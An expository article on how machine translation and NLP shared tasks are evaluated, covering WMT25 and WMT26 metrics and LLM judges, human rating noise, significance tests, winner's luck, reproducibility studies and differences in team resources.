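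The English-to-Czech scores are what one would expect of a system tuned to trained metrics. Shy-hunyuan-MT was well ahead of Gemini on XCOMET (0.639 to 0.574) and also led on the other two trained metrics, but the two language-model judges rated Gemini slightly higher. However, the judges may simply prefer the style of other large language models.

Later work on the same human ratings suggests that the trained metrics ranked the whole field poorly, not just one entry. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) compared metric rankings of 37 WMT25 systems with the human rankings, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The average over seven language pairs was 0.29 for MetricX, 0.17 for CometKiwi and 0.12 for XCOMET. A τ of 0.12 means that the metric put only about 56% of pairs of systems in the same order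 as the human rankings. This doesn't prove that training caused the mismatch, because a metric that easily separates good translations from broken ones can still fail to order the good ones when most systems are good.

Training on metrics explains the Egyptian Arabic result less well. It might lift a mediocre system above better ones, but a score of 3.2 means that raters found almost nothing acceptable. A more plausible cause is that the system wrote in the wrong variety of Arabic. The task asked for Egyptian Arabic, the spoken variety, and a system that wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, would produce fluent text that failed the task. The language-model judges would also have missed this error, since they gave the system about 75 out of 100 even though their prompt named the target language. In that case, the metrics failed because they could not detect the error,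 whether or not anyone had trained on them.

Kanojia and colleagues found the same failure on a larger scale while preparing material for the 2026 task (WMT26). They generated 26 candidate translations of each document with seven models and used two trained metrics to choose the best. Of the 3,277 chosen translations, 145 were in the wrong language, not counting nine false alarms in Indonesian. Fluent Russian was chosen over correct Kazakh, and fluent Ukrainian over Belarusian, which happened in 63 of the 198 Belarusian documents.

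The organisers also point out that the metrics score each paragraph without the rest of its document, and score speech against automatic transcripts that contain mistakes, whereas the annotators could watch the video. Both differences could distort a ranking, but neither would easily put the same system first in almost every pair.

### Refusing to answer at MAGMaR 2026

A metric can also penalise behaviour that readers want. At MAGMaR 2026, a workshop on searching and writing from video, each system received a set of videos, a question and a persona, such as a policy analyst who wants to understand the 2025 Canadian election, and had to write an article that cited the videos. Some questions came from people who had seen only the titles, so the videos did not always contain the answer. Four teams entered 16 systems. Three people rated the articles for 19 questions, and MiRAGE, an automatic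 framework, measured how much of each article the evidence supported (precision) and how much of the expected information it contained (recall).

The system that people rated highest, MARQUIS-iter-qa-base, broke each question into smaller ones and declined to answer those that the videos did not cover. Its average rating was 3.83, against 3.09 for the organisers' baseline, but its information precision on MiRAGE was only 0.35, against the baseline's 0.76. Martin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Findings of the MAGMaR 2026 Shared Task*, say that annotators rewarded the refusals while MiRAGE counted them as missing information.

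Missing information should mainly lower recall, but the winner lost more in precision, and its recall was only a little below the baseline's (0.31 to 0.41). This may be because MiRAGE treats a sentence such as "the videos do not report the turnout" as a claim and finds nothing in the videos to support it. Martin and colleagues describe the penalty as a recall problem in one place and a precision problem in another, so the cause remains unclear.

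Refusals may not explain all of the winner's success, because annotators also seemed to like how a series of questions organised the article. A sister system that answered the small questions in one pass, without follow-ups, had nearly the same MiRAGE scores as the winner but an average rating of only 3.07. The second-placed system, TRACE-04, had a rating of 3.83 and a precision of 0.64, so a system can please readers and still do fairly well on the metric.

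This disagreement can arise without overfitting. But a team that tuned its next system on MiRAGE would train it to stop reporting gaps, and the system would do the same on any new set of videos.

### When the judge is also the teacher

The risk is greatest when a team trains its system using the same language-model judge that the organisers use for scoring. The team generates several outputs for each input, scores them with the judge, and trains the system to produce more outputs like the high-scoring ones. This training does not penalise mistakes that the judge cannot detect. The organisers' scoring misses the same mistakes, so the system's score rises while its faults go uncounted. As a result, the judge's scores are least reliable for the systems that used it most in training.

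The organisers of WMT25 added GEMBA-ESA to AutoRank, the automatic ranking, partly to offset the advantage of systems that choose among candidate outputs with trained metrics, but some teams had used GEMBA-ESA as a training reward. Fifteen teams filtered their training data with methods such as language-model judges or CometKiwi. The organisers had encouraged this filtering by publishing scores from an older CometKiwi model alongside the recommended training data, and they then used that model's successor in AutoRank.

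MAGMaR 2026 had a similar overlap. CLUE, the model MiRAGE uses to decide whether evidence supports a claim, also filtered the claims in one entry, MARQUIS-Ginger. That entry had the highest precision of all 16 systems for both information (0.78) and citations (0.64), but people ranked it sixth. Checking claims against evidence may have improved the article, but the precision scores cannot show by how much, because the filter had already removed the claims that the metric's own model would have rejected.

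*North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes Cohere's entry to WMT26, a model trained in five steps. The fourth step was reinforcement learning with a language-model judge as the reward. The model's average GEMBA-ESA score on WMT25 texts in 14 languages rose from 71.3 to 80.1 over the first three steps, but was 80.0 after the fourth. Translations generally became more faithful to the source, but they got worse in a few languages with little training data, which the team attributes to the judge's weakness in those languages. The final step, aimed at the affected languages, raised the score to 81.8.

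The human results from WMT25 show how wrong a judge can be in a language its developers did not prioritise. Command A, which Cohere had not optimised for Icelandic, scored the professional Icelandic translations about 15 points lower than GPT-4.1 did. Human annotators put those translations alone in first place, 20 points above the best system.

Some people help run this evaluation and also enter systems in it. Tom Kocmi, the lead author of Cohere's paper, helped devise GEMBA-ESA and is an organiser of the WMT task, which he discloses. In 2025, Cohere's Command A was one of AutoRank's judges, and Cohere also entered a system built on it. The published scores show no obvious favouritism. In Czech, Command A ranked Cohere's entry fifth, GPT-4.1 ranked it sixth, and human evaluators ranked it fifth or sixth.

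Teams can also use a judge after training. For WMT26, a University of Amsterdam team had two models each write eight successive versions of a translation, then used Gemini 3.5 Flash to compare the versions in pairs and pick a winner (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026, *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*). The team first tested this judge on WMT25 outputs with human ratings. For English to Chinese, the judge's ranking correlated with the human ranking at τ = 0.22, compared with 0.05 for the best of six trained metrics. The judge was the better guide, so using it probably improved the translations. But if the organisers scored the results with a similar judge, the translations would already have been selected for what that judge prefers.

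### Mixing metrics and keeping them secret

Combining several metrics is the usual defence, because a system would have to exploit weaknesses in all of them at once. WMT25's AutoRank is such a combination, and it shows the limits of the approach. The trained metrics come from different developers, but all were trained on human ratings of translations and tend to make the same mistakes. Over Kanojia and colleagues' full pool of candidates, the three metrics correlated at 0.79 to 0.87, mostly because they gave low scores to the same broken translations. A weighted mixture of the three reached a τ of 0.26 with the human ranking of WMT25 systems, slightly below MetricX alone.

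Adding a different kind of check helped much more. Kanojia and colleagues added a simple language-identification program and lowered the score of any candidate in the wrong language. All 154 flagged translations disappeared, and MetricX scores barely fell. They had earlier tried comparing candidates with one another, which still left 87. When several models write Russian in place of Kazakh, their translations resemble each other and look like a consensus. The language check sometimes mistook Indonesian for Malay and marked down correct text.

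Organisers could also keep the metric secret until the deadline. Teams could not then train on it directly, but they could train on similar metrics and would probably gain most of the same advantage. A secret metric also makes it harder for honest teams to check their work. If the organisers reveal the metric after the deadline, they need a new one the next year to keep it secret. If they never reveal it, nobody else can reproduce the scores.

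Machine-generated reference texts create a different kind of overlap. WMT26 had no human references for many language pairs, so Kanojia and colleagues built substitutes from the best machine translations they could select. GPT-5.5 wrote 23% of them. When the participating systems were scored against these references with chrF, an older version of chrF++, GPT-5.5 came first, but human evaluators ranked it eighth.

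### Sending every system to people at WMT26

For 2026, the organisers stopped using AutoRank as a filter. In March, *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced that people would judge all the systems, and WMT said it would publish no preliminary automatic ranking. It reserved the right to exclude broken systems, and the worst unconstrained ones if far too many teams entered. The organisers changed the human evaluation in two ways to make judging all the systems affordable.

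The first was to show annotators several translations of the same document side by side, so that they read the source only once. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, tested the idea with professional translators on ten English–Japanese translations from WMT25. Annotators took 77.8 seconds per passage when they saw one translation at a time and 53.7 seconds when they saw three, and two annotators' scores for the same passage also differed less. Adding a fourth translation did not reduce the time further. A translation received very slightly lower scores when a stronger one was on the screen.

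The second change was to spend less time on weak systems, which WMT planned to judge "less and less". *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026), co-written by several WMT organisers, describes a simple way to do this. Annotators first rate every system on a few items. A program then repeatedly picks the next system to rate, with a probability proportional to 1 divided by its current rank.

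With 20 systems and 2,000 ratings, an even split would give each system 100. Under this rule, if the ranks stayed the same throughout, the top system would get about 556 ratings and the last about 28. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, so the top system's average would be more than twice as precise as under the even split, and the last system's about half as precise. Zouhar and colleagues prove that this allocation is best if correct order matters most at the top (with weights of 1 over the rank squared) and all systems' scores vary equally, though they admit that the scores don't vary quite equally in practice.

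Some systems may be rated on easier items than others, so the method estimates each item's difficulty and predicts the missing scores. A system that scores badly on its first few items by chance also drops in rank and then gets fewer chances to recover. That is a much smaller fault than excluding a system from the human evaluation altogether, because every system keeps some chance of another rating.

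Teams also lost the automatic ranking, which the organisers had published in 2025 to help them write system papers due before the human results. In 2026 Cohere ran its own comparison on the WMT26 test texts, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge. Its model scored higher than every rival it tested that had fewer than a trillion parameters. That result may be right, but it comes from the same kind of judge that had guided the model's training.

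The organisers presented the human results at the conference in Budapest in November 2026. Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists their findings paper, subtitled "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale", first in the programme. Kanojia and colleagues could use the results to check their own choices, because they had entered their machine-made references as a competing system. Their selector, which used MetricX plus the language check, had often chosen small open models specialised in translation over GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

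Human annotators disagreed with many of those choices. They scored the selected translations from the two large commercial models within two points of the strongest systems in the contest, but scored those from specialised open models 14 to 17 points below the strongest systems, and 24 points below on spoken material. Harder documents do not explain the difference, since Gemini's translations scored almost the same on both groups of documents (82.8 and 82.5). As at WMT25, a trained metric had overrated specialised translation models, this time after the language check had removed texts in the wrong language.

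The machine-made references were still useful for ranking other systems. On the 1,363 passages that also had a translation written from scratch by a person, Kanojia and colleagues used chrF to rank 30 systems against each set of references. The τ with the human ranking was 0.83 for the machine-made references and 0.82 for the human ones. These values are surprisingly high for a metric that only compares strings of letters, and which the WMT25 organisers had described as a poor match for human judgment. This may be partly because few teams now train their systems to maximise chrF. The 30 systems also probably included some weak ones that any metric would rank last, which makes high agreement easier.

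## What a place in the ranking tells you

Human ratings avoid the faults of automatic metrics, but they are noisy too. Two systems almost never get the same average, so organisers can usually rank them, even when the order would change with other texts or raters. A system's score is its average rating, and its rank is its position when systems are sorted by score. Its rank range is the span of places it could occupy, given which differences from its neighbours are statistically significant. A cluster is a group of systems whose ranges overlap with one another but not with any range outside the group.

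### From scores to clusters

WMT25 published scores and rank ranges for each language pair. These were the top ten for Czech to Ukrainian, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Rank | System | Score | Rank range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.9 | 1–2 |
| 2 | GPT-4.1 | 92.1 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 91.8 | 2–3 |
| 4 | GemTrans | 90.2 | 4–8 |
| 5 | Human translation | 90.1 | 4–6 |
| 6 | Mistral Medium | 89.4 | 4–10 |
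| 7 | Claude 4 | 89.1 | 6–10 |
| 8 | DeepSeek V3 | 89.0 | 4–10 |
| 9 | Cohere's entry | 88.7 | 6–10 |
| 10 | Gemma 3 27B | 88.6 | 6–10 |

Kocmi and colleagues found each system's range by starting at its rank and moving up and down the list until they reached a system that differed from it significantly. Gemini differed significantly from Shy-hunyuan-MT but not from GPT-4.1, so its range is 1–2. GPT-4.1 differed from GemTrans but not from Gemini or Shy-hunyuan-MT, so its range is 1–3. Shy-hunyuan-MT differed from Gemini above it and GemTrans below it, so its range is 2–3.

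The first system ties with the second, and the second with the third, but the first and third differ significantly. A tie here only means that the evidence was too weak to separate two systems. The gaps of 0.8 and 0.3 points were each too small to be significant, but the combined gap of 1.1 points was large enough.

All three systems belong to the first cluster because their ranges overlap. Shy-hunyuan-MT's builders can truthfully say that it finished in the winning cluster, although it was worse than Gemini according to the test. The next seven systems form the second cluster. The third cluster runs from 11th place (score 86.4, range 11–12) to 17th place (score 82.7, range 15–17). Those two systems are clearly unequal, but they share a cluster because a chain of ties connects them.

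Gemini was the best system in 14 language pairs, but leaving human translations aside, it was alone in the top cluster in only nine of them and shared it with other systems in the other five.

These ranges are based on the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which takes the difference between two systems' ratings for each passage. It ranks these differences by size, ignoring which system was better, then adds up the ranks in favour of each system. If the systems are equally good, the two sums should be similar.

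Suppose system A beats system B by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points on five passages and loses by 20 on a sixth. A's average is 0.8 points lower, but its rank sum is 15 to B's 6. Six passages are too few for this to be significant, but the example shows why test results don't always follow the averages. In the Czech–Ukrainian results, the human translation differed significantly from Claude 4 but not from DeepSeek, which had a slightly lower average than Claude 4. From English to Chinese, Algharb was alone in first place with 88.4, ahead of Shy-hunyuan-MT with 88.2. Shy-hunyuan-MT was 1.3 points ahead of Claude 4, but that difference was not significant.

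### What the test leaves out

WMT25 counted a difference as significant if p < 0.05, which means that a difference that large would occur less than 5% of the time between equally good systems. Annotators rated 19 Czech-to-Ukrainian systems, giving 171 pairs. If all 19 were equally good, about nine pairs would still count as significantly different. Some of the 19 are clearly better than others, so the real number of false differences is probably lower. But false differences are most likely between systems of similar quality, where readers care most about the order.

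WMT25 used the same threshold for every pair. The simplest correction, dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons, would lower it to about 0.0003, widen the rank ranges and merge some clusters. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers from 1981 to 2024 and lists uncorrected comparisons among the recurring problems.

The test also assumes that the passages are independent. In WMT25, all the English literary passages came from two chapters of one story. A system that handled the narrator's voice badly would lose points on passage after passage, and the test would count each loss as independent evidence. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using a test that keeps the passages of a document together.

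Neither test shows whether other annotators would agree. One person did all the rating from Czech to German, and one did all of it from English to Czech. Gemini was alone in first place in both pairs, with a rank range of 1–1. That result may well hold with other annotators, but the rank range is not evidence that it would.

### Texts, annotators, instructions and domains

A ranking depends on which texts are sampled. After selecting difficult documents for some domains, the WMT25 organisers had people rate only half of the test data. They compared the systems' translations of each source text by shared strings of letters, and kept the half of the texts with the least similar translations. This saves money, because passages that every system translates the same way cannot help to rank the systems.

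Favoring passages that the systems translate differently also changes what the scores mean. If two systems differ by two points on the selected half of the test set and are equal on the rest, they differ by one point overall. A mistake that all the systems make in the same words may go unnoticed, because passages with similar translations are less likely to be selected. The human scores are therefore useful for comparing systems but do not show how well a system translates ordinary text.

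Annotators also add noise. To measure agreement, WMT25 had all the annotators for a language pair rate the same control passages, then calculated the correlation between their scores. The correlation was 0.17 for Maasai, 0.23 for Chinese, 0.35 for Czech to Ukrainian and 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic.

These figures depend heavily on how much the translations vary in quality. Nearly all the Maasai translations were unusable, and even the best system scored only 9.8, so the annotators had few differences to agree on. From English to Egyptian Arabic, some systems scored above 70 and others below 4. Annotators were told to give zero to a translation in the wrong language, which makes agreement easy, so the figure of 0.96 does not show that they could reliably order two good translations. A test can still find differences when agreement is only 0.17. In Maasai, Gemini's 9.8 ranked significantly above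 the human translation's 9.6, but that difference has little practical use.

Averaging over many texts can compensate for poor agreement on each one. Riley and colleagues collected nearly 140,000 ratings from professional translators and used Kendall's τ to measure how closely pairs of translators agreed when ranking the same systems. On single documents, the average τ was 0.40 for English to German and 0.29 for English to Chinese. Over all the documents that both translators had rated, it rose to 0.69 for German and 0.85 for Chinese.

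Raters can agree closely even when the rating scale is faulty. In Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), *Rating the Raters*, nine language models rated social media comments for hate speech. They agreed well on whether a comment called for violence (0.758 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but for some neighbouring answer options, the more extreme answer took less to trigger than the milder one. The study's statistical model estimates how hateful a comment is separately from how severely each rater scores, which a plain average cannot do.

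A harsh rater who happens to receive more of one system's texts can distort the ranking. Riley and colleagues therefore recommend that the same person rate every system's output for a given input. They also advise organisers with a fixed budget to buy one rating per text and cover more texts. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) likewise found that rating the same documents for every system helps. WMT25 collected two ratings per passage, which let the organisers measure agreement but left money for fewer passages.

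Collecting more ratings does not remove errors caused by unclear instructions. Serbian has two alphabets, and the WMT25 task asked for Cyrillic. Some annotators marked every word of a translation in the Latin alphabet as an error, and gave such passages scores from 10 to 90. A translation researcher later re-rated 40 documents for nine of the translations. Claude 4 and ONLINE-B had officially scored about 90 and the UvA-MT system 76, but in the second evaluation the three were comparable. One person's ratings of 40 documents are not enough to overturn the official result, but they suggest that a good part of the 14-point gap came from the alphabet.

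The ranking also depends on how much weight organisers give each domain. WMT25 averaged over all passages, so domains with more passages counted for more. For Czech–Ukrainian, Gemini led in education and speech, Shy-hunyuan-MT in news and GPT-4.1 in social media. A simple average over news, social media and speech gives them 91.5, 91.3 and 91.4, so nearly all of Gemini's lead came from the education domain, a set of school exercises. Algharb finished 14th overall but second on news, so a news publisher who read only the main table would have missed one of the best systems for news.

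Gemini's result for Egyptian Arabic is the extreme case. It had the highest scores for literature, social media and speech, ahead of the human translation, but scored 0.9 for news, perhaps because it wrote the news in formal Arabic, as newspapers do. Its average of 60.6 put it fourth, with a rank range of 4–4. The ranking therefore looked certain, even though nobody reading a single domain would have placed it fourth.

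### The winner's luck

Suppose that 20 systems are equally good and each score has a standard error of one point. On average, the winner's score will be about 1.9 points above its true value. This excess grows with the number of systems, averaging 0.6 points with two, 1.2 with five and 2.5 with 100. The same effect benefits a company that tests many private variants and publishes the best, but a contest produces it without any private testing.

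This calculation assumes that chance affects each system's score independently. If all the systems translate the same passages, a hard set lowers every score, and this shared error does not affect who wins. If half of the variance is shared, the winner's excess falls from 1.9 points to about 1.3. The excess is also smaller when one system is much better than the rest.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the excess in the winner's score on 14 public benchmarks. It ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and was more than one point on half of them. They drew many smaller random test sets from each real one, ranked the systems on each small set, and measured how far the winner's score there exceeded the same system's score on the full set. They then scaled the result to the size of the full test.

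Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming rather than writing but has the same kind of leaderboard. Two of its 173 entries tied for first place by solving 79.2% of 500 tasks, and the method estimated that their scores were about 0.9 points too high. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven of them by less than 0.9 points. In the random draws, each of the two leaders came first about 30% of the time, and the third-placed entry did so 26% of the time. Thirteen entries belonged to the leading tier.

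Xu and colleagues' tiers are stricter than WMT's clusters because all the rank ranges in a tier must share at least one place. If WMT25 had grouped its Czech–Ukrainian ranges by this rule, the third cluster would have split into two tiers, one for 11th to 13th place and one for 14th to 17th.

### How large a test has to be

Random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of texts, so halving the winner's excess takes four times as many texts. Suppose ratings of one system have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 400 independent ratings, the standard error is 20/√400, or one point, as in the contest of 20 equal systems. To reduce the winner's excess from 1.9 points to 0.5, the organisers would need about 5,600 ratings per system.

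A second, smaller round of ratings would cost much less. The organisers could use the first round to choose the winner, then have people rate its output on new texts and publish only the second score, so that luck on the first texts wouldn't affect the published result. Xu and colleagues used this idea to check their correction. They ranked the systems on half of each benchmark and scored them again on the other half. The winner's score was off by an average of 2.38 points without the correction and 0.73 with it.

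Finding out which of two systems is better is a separate problem. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. For two systems rated on the same texts, a common formula for the number of texts that gives 80% power at the 0.05 threshold is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

If the differences between two systems' ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a true difference of two points in average score takes about 800 texts, and detecting a one-point difference takes about 3,100. Annotators in recent shared tasks have typically rated a few hundred texts per system.

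With 200 texts, a real one-point difference would reach significance only about 11% of the time, when the measured difference happened to be at least 2.8 points. So a small test usually misses a small improvement, and exaggerates it when it does find one. Dhar and colleagues trace the warning about exaggeration to a 2020 study of statistical power in NLP. Organisers can easily calculate power in advance, but they need an estimate of s, which they can get from the previous year's ratings.

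### What happened when laboratories repeated evaluations

A calculation of this kind accounts for chance in the selection of texts. Measuring how much the raters and the procedure matter requires running the evaluation again. Riley and colleagues simulated this by repeatedly drawing smaller studies from their own ratings. They estimated the probability that a second study would preserve the order of every pair of systems that had differed significantly in the first. When they also required those differences to be significant again, the probability was consistently near zero.

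Laboratories have done the same with new raters. ReproHum, a British-funded project with partner laboratories in several countries, selected published human evaluations and had two laboratories repeat part of each one, the rating of one quality, such as fluency, on one dataset. The original researchers supplied details of their procedure, and the project's coordinators settled anything unclear. The teams were not allowed to discuss their work with each other. Many of the results appeared through the ReproNLP shared task.

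Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, report eight new studies that repeated six experiments:

| What the raters judged | Raters in the original | Pairs of systems in the same order when repeated |
|---|---|---|
| How informative summaries in another language were | 7 | 6 of 6 |
| Whether paraphrases kept the meaning | Unknown | 6 of 6 in both repeats |
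| Readability of questions and answers about children's stories | 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Overall quality of summaries of long documents | 4 | 1 of 1, then 0 of 1 |
| Whether sentences rewritten in a new style kept the meaning | 6 | 6 of 15 |
| Whether definitions of scientific terms contained errors | 2 | 1 of 3 (0 of 3 under a looser count) |

In five of the eight repeats, every pair of systems kept its original order. Across all eight, 29 of 41 pairs (71%) did, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

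Some reversals were to be expected, because the comparison counts every pair of systems, whether or not the original difference was significant. In the experiment on rewritten sentences, five of the six systems originally scored between 85 and 90, so small errors could easily reorder them. But close scores don't explain every reversal. In that same experiment, the system that originally scored highest, with 90, came last in the repeat, with 46. In the experiment on definitions, the original raters found errors in 16% of one system's texts and 67% of another's, whereas the new raters found them in 57% and 54%.

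Systems can also keep the same order when their scores change. The new raters of the children's stories scored every system 0.6 to 0.9 points lower on a five-point scale but ranked them in the same order. Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, repeated a ranking of three kinds of explanation for 40 fact-checked claims and concluded that their results supported the original paper's main findings, with slight variation. By Belz and colleagues' measure of the spread between original and repeated scores, the same experiment had only medium reproducibility. By this measure, about eight of the 26 sets of evaluations from 2023 to 2025 had good reproducibility, 13 medium and five poor.

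The more repeatable experiments tended to have more raters, simpler questions and fewer possible answers. Asking raters which of several texts was better worked somewhat better than asking for a score for each text. The two least repeatable experiments asked people to count things, such as redundant statements or facts that contradicted the data. This is a problem for researchers who want to replace rating scales with error marking. However, one of these experiments had only two raters, and Riley and colleagues' trained translators agreed fairly well on the order of systems when they marked errors. Because the 26 sets differ in many ways at once, nobody can tell from them which feature makes an evaluation repeatable.

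In 2025, when a repeat study disagreed with the original, the ReproNLP organisers asked several language models to do the same rating task. The models' ratings agreed with the original study on definitions, and with the original and the first repeat on summaries of long documents. Their ratings of rewritten sentences were inconclusive. The organisers treat such agreement as evidence of which result is closer to the truth, but it is weak evidence, because language models can share a bias with one group of raters, and the original paper may have been in some models' training data. The method is also somewhat circular, since researchers increasingly use human ratings to check language-model judges, as *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) points out.

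The 2025 edition had no participants from outside ReproHum, and its organisers expect it to be the last.

### Giving the leaders more ratings

Organisers who cannot afford thousands of ratings for every system can concentrate their ratings on the top systems, as WMT planned to do in 2026. The rule that Zouhar and colleagues proposed makes the top systems' scores more precise, which removes much of the luck from the winner's score.

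However, the method's correction for easier and harder texts assumes that a hard text is equally hard for every system, because it predicts a missing rating by adding an estimate for the text to an estimate for the system. Gemini's Egyptian Arabic scores badly violate this assumption. If annotators had started with the news, Gemini would have dropped to the bottom of the ranking, and the correction would have predicted poor scores for it on the literature, social media posts and speech that it translated best.

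When a system gets lucky early, it moves up, gets more ratings, and loses its undeserved lead. Early bad luck tends to last, so scores near the bottom are more often too low than too high. The rank ranges are also less informative near the bottom, because a paired test can use only texts on which annotators rated both systems, and weak systems have few such texts.

The ranking also depends on the algorithm that chooses which system to rate next. One standard method always picks the system with the highest sum of its current average and an allowance for uncertainty. Zouhar and colleagues show that this method may never reach the right ranking, however many ratings the organisers buy. Their own rule does reach it if annotators see the texts in an unbiased order, because every system always has some chance of being rated again. But the rule uses only ranks, so it keeps selecting a leader that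 is already far ahead. They therefore also propose an alternative that chooses the rating that should most increase confidence in the order, with more weight on the top places. This method has to estimate how much each system's scores vary, and those estimates are uncertain after the first few ratings.

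## Comparing systems when teams start from different resources

A ranking with narrow rank ranges settles which system did better on the test texts, but readers usually want to know why. They see that team A beat team B and conclude that A's method is better. That follows only if the teams were alike in everything except method, and in a shared task they almost never are. They can differ in at least seven ways:

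- They start from different base models. At WMT25, Kocmi and colleagues counted seven submissions built on Qwen, six on EuroLLM and four on Gemma, and some companies used models of their own.
- They train on different data. Sixteen WMT25 teams generated synthetic training data, and companies may own texts that nobody else can use.
- They have different amounts of computing power. Nissim, Abzianidze and colleagues (2017), in *Sharing Is Caring*, cite a team that reached the top scores at WMT in 2013 with the help of a terabyte of memory, which raised its BLEU score by about 0.8%. At WMT26, Wu and colleagues spent computing power on the test texts themselves. If each of their 16 versions of a passage met every other version once, the judge made 120 comparisons per passage.
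- Some combine the outputs of several models, a practice called ensembling. *Beyond Free-Form Generation*, the 2026 study of competition systems, found it in 331 of the 454 Kaggle solutions with known methods.
- Some put in more working hours. WMT25's summary table of systems has columns for base model, size, data, training and post-processing, but none for staff time or computing power.
- Some already know the task, as RDFpyrealb's builders did in GEM's 2024 contest.
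- Some know the organisers, or are the organisers, and have seen the data before anyone else.

### One gap, two explanations

Suppose that in the restaurant contest team A fine-tunes a new language model in the ordinary way, and its system scores 84 out of 100. Team B starts from an older model and adds a checking step, which compares each draft with the record and rewrites it if a fact is missing. Its system scores 81. Call the gain from the newer model b and the gain from the checking step m. If the two gains simply add up, the contest yields one equation:

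b − m = 3

With two unknowns, endless pairs of values fit. These are two of them:

| System | If b = 9 and m = 6 | If b = 2 and m = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, ordinary training | 75 | 82 |
| Older model with checking step (team B) | 81 | 81 |
| Newer model, ordinary training (team A) | 84 | 84 |
| Newer model with checking step | 90 | 83 |

If the left column is true, the losing team's checking step is an excellent idea, and anyone who copies A's system without it scores six points lower than they could. If the right column is true, the checking step does slight harm. The contest scored only the two middle rows, which are the same in both columns, so collecting more ratings would not show which column is true.

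A controlled comparison fills in the other two rows. Researchers train the older model without the checking step, add the step to the newer model, and score all four systems on the same texts. This measures the effect of the step on each model, and the two results may differ. If the older model scored 75 without the step and the newer model scored 85 with it, the step would add six points to the older model but only one to the newer, perhaps because the newer model seldom leaves out a fact.

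Such a comparison needs precise scores. If each score has an independent standard error of one point, each estimate of the step's effect has a standard error of 1.4 points, and the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of two points. Each added ingredient also doubles the number of systems, so a full comparison of seven ingredients takes 128 systems. Ablation, which removes one ingredient at a time from the full system and scores each result, takes only eight. But if two ingredients do the same job, removing either one changes little, and both look useless.

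### Entries that share a base model

Shared tasks sometimes include a partly controlled comparison by accident. GemTrans started from Gemma 3 27B, which the WMT25 organisers also entered unchanged. From Czech to Ukrainian, GemTrans finished 1.6 points ahead of Gemma. That gap measures the combined effect of the synthetic data, further training and automatic output correction that the GemTrans team added, though it may not be significant because the published rank ranges overlap. Shy-hunyuan-MT finished another 1.6 points ahead of GemTrans, but the two systems differed in both base model and training, so nobody can attribute that gap to a method.

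*Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026), a contest on Arabic question answering, offers more such pairs. Teams had to detect hallucinations, false or unsupported claims that a language model presents as fact. In one subtask, the answers came from language models that had supplied none of the training data. The team NAMAA won it with 76.7 on a scale where guessing gets 50 and a perfect detector gets 100. The overview compares this with the organisers' best baseline, which scored 73.9 and used a different base model, MARBERT. NAMAA had started from CAMeLBERT, and the organisers' CAMeLBERT baseline scored 70.1. The 2.8-point gain over the best baseline matters to someone choosing a detector, but the 6.6-point gain over the CAMeLBERT baseline is the better estimate of what NAMAA's own work contributed.

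The same comparison on another subtask, with new questions but familiar language models, shows a gain of only 1.4 points for NAMAA. REGLAT won that subtask with a combination of three models that scored 77.2. One of the three, ARBERT, scored 76.4 as a plain baseline, higher than six of the seven teams. Without the baselines, readers might have credited the leading teams' methods with results that came mostly from their starting models.

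Entries that share a base model can still differ in other ways that affect their scores. In the contest's general-knowledge subtask, two teams adapted the same seven-billion-parameter model, ALLaM, with similar lightweight fine-tuning. One scored 85.7 and the other 72.2. The base model cannot explain the 13.5-point gap, but differences in the teams' training examples, procedures or effort could.

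### Which teams finish near the top

Nissim and colleagues reviewed about 100 shared tasks held between 2014 and 2016 to see whether some kinds of team did better. They converted each place into a normalised rank, so that they could compare contests of different sizes:

normalised rank = (place − 1) / (number of teams − 1)

The winner gets 0 and the last team gets 1. The third column below shows the averages as places in an 11-team contest.

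| Who was on the team | Number of teams | Average normalised rank (place among 11) | Average number of entrants | Teams with a system paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody from a company | 732 | 0.52 (6.2) | 12.1 | 90% |
| Company staff and others | 85 | 0.22 (3.2) | 8.6 | 95% |
| Only company staff | 93 | 0.23 (3.3) | 7.5 | 97% |
| Organisers of the task | 56 | 0.08 (1.8) | 3.5 | 98% |

Companies did much better than other teams, but these figures don't measure how much resources help. Companies probably enter contests close to their products, and those that expect a poor result may withdraw. If company teams were no better than others, but every one heading for the lower half withdrew, the rest would have an average normalised rank of roughly 0.25, close to the figures in the table. Withdrawal on that scale seems unlikely, but Nissim and colleagues could not measure it because the overviews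 don't record teams that withdraw.

The organisers' average of 0.08 is even more striking. Nissim and colleagues suggest that it partly reflects the small number of entrants in those tasks. A small field cannot explain it alone, since a team placed at random averages 0.5 however many rivals it has. But small contests may attract fewer experts, and an organiser of a task on a rare language may be one of the few people able to enter. Nissim and colleagues also say that organisers took part in 5.8% of the tasks, but they probably meant 5.8% of the teams, which is the share that the 56 organiser teams make up in the table. With 3.5 entrants per task, 56 teams would need at least 16 tasks, which is more than 5.8% of the total.

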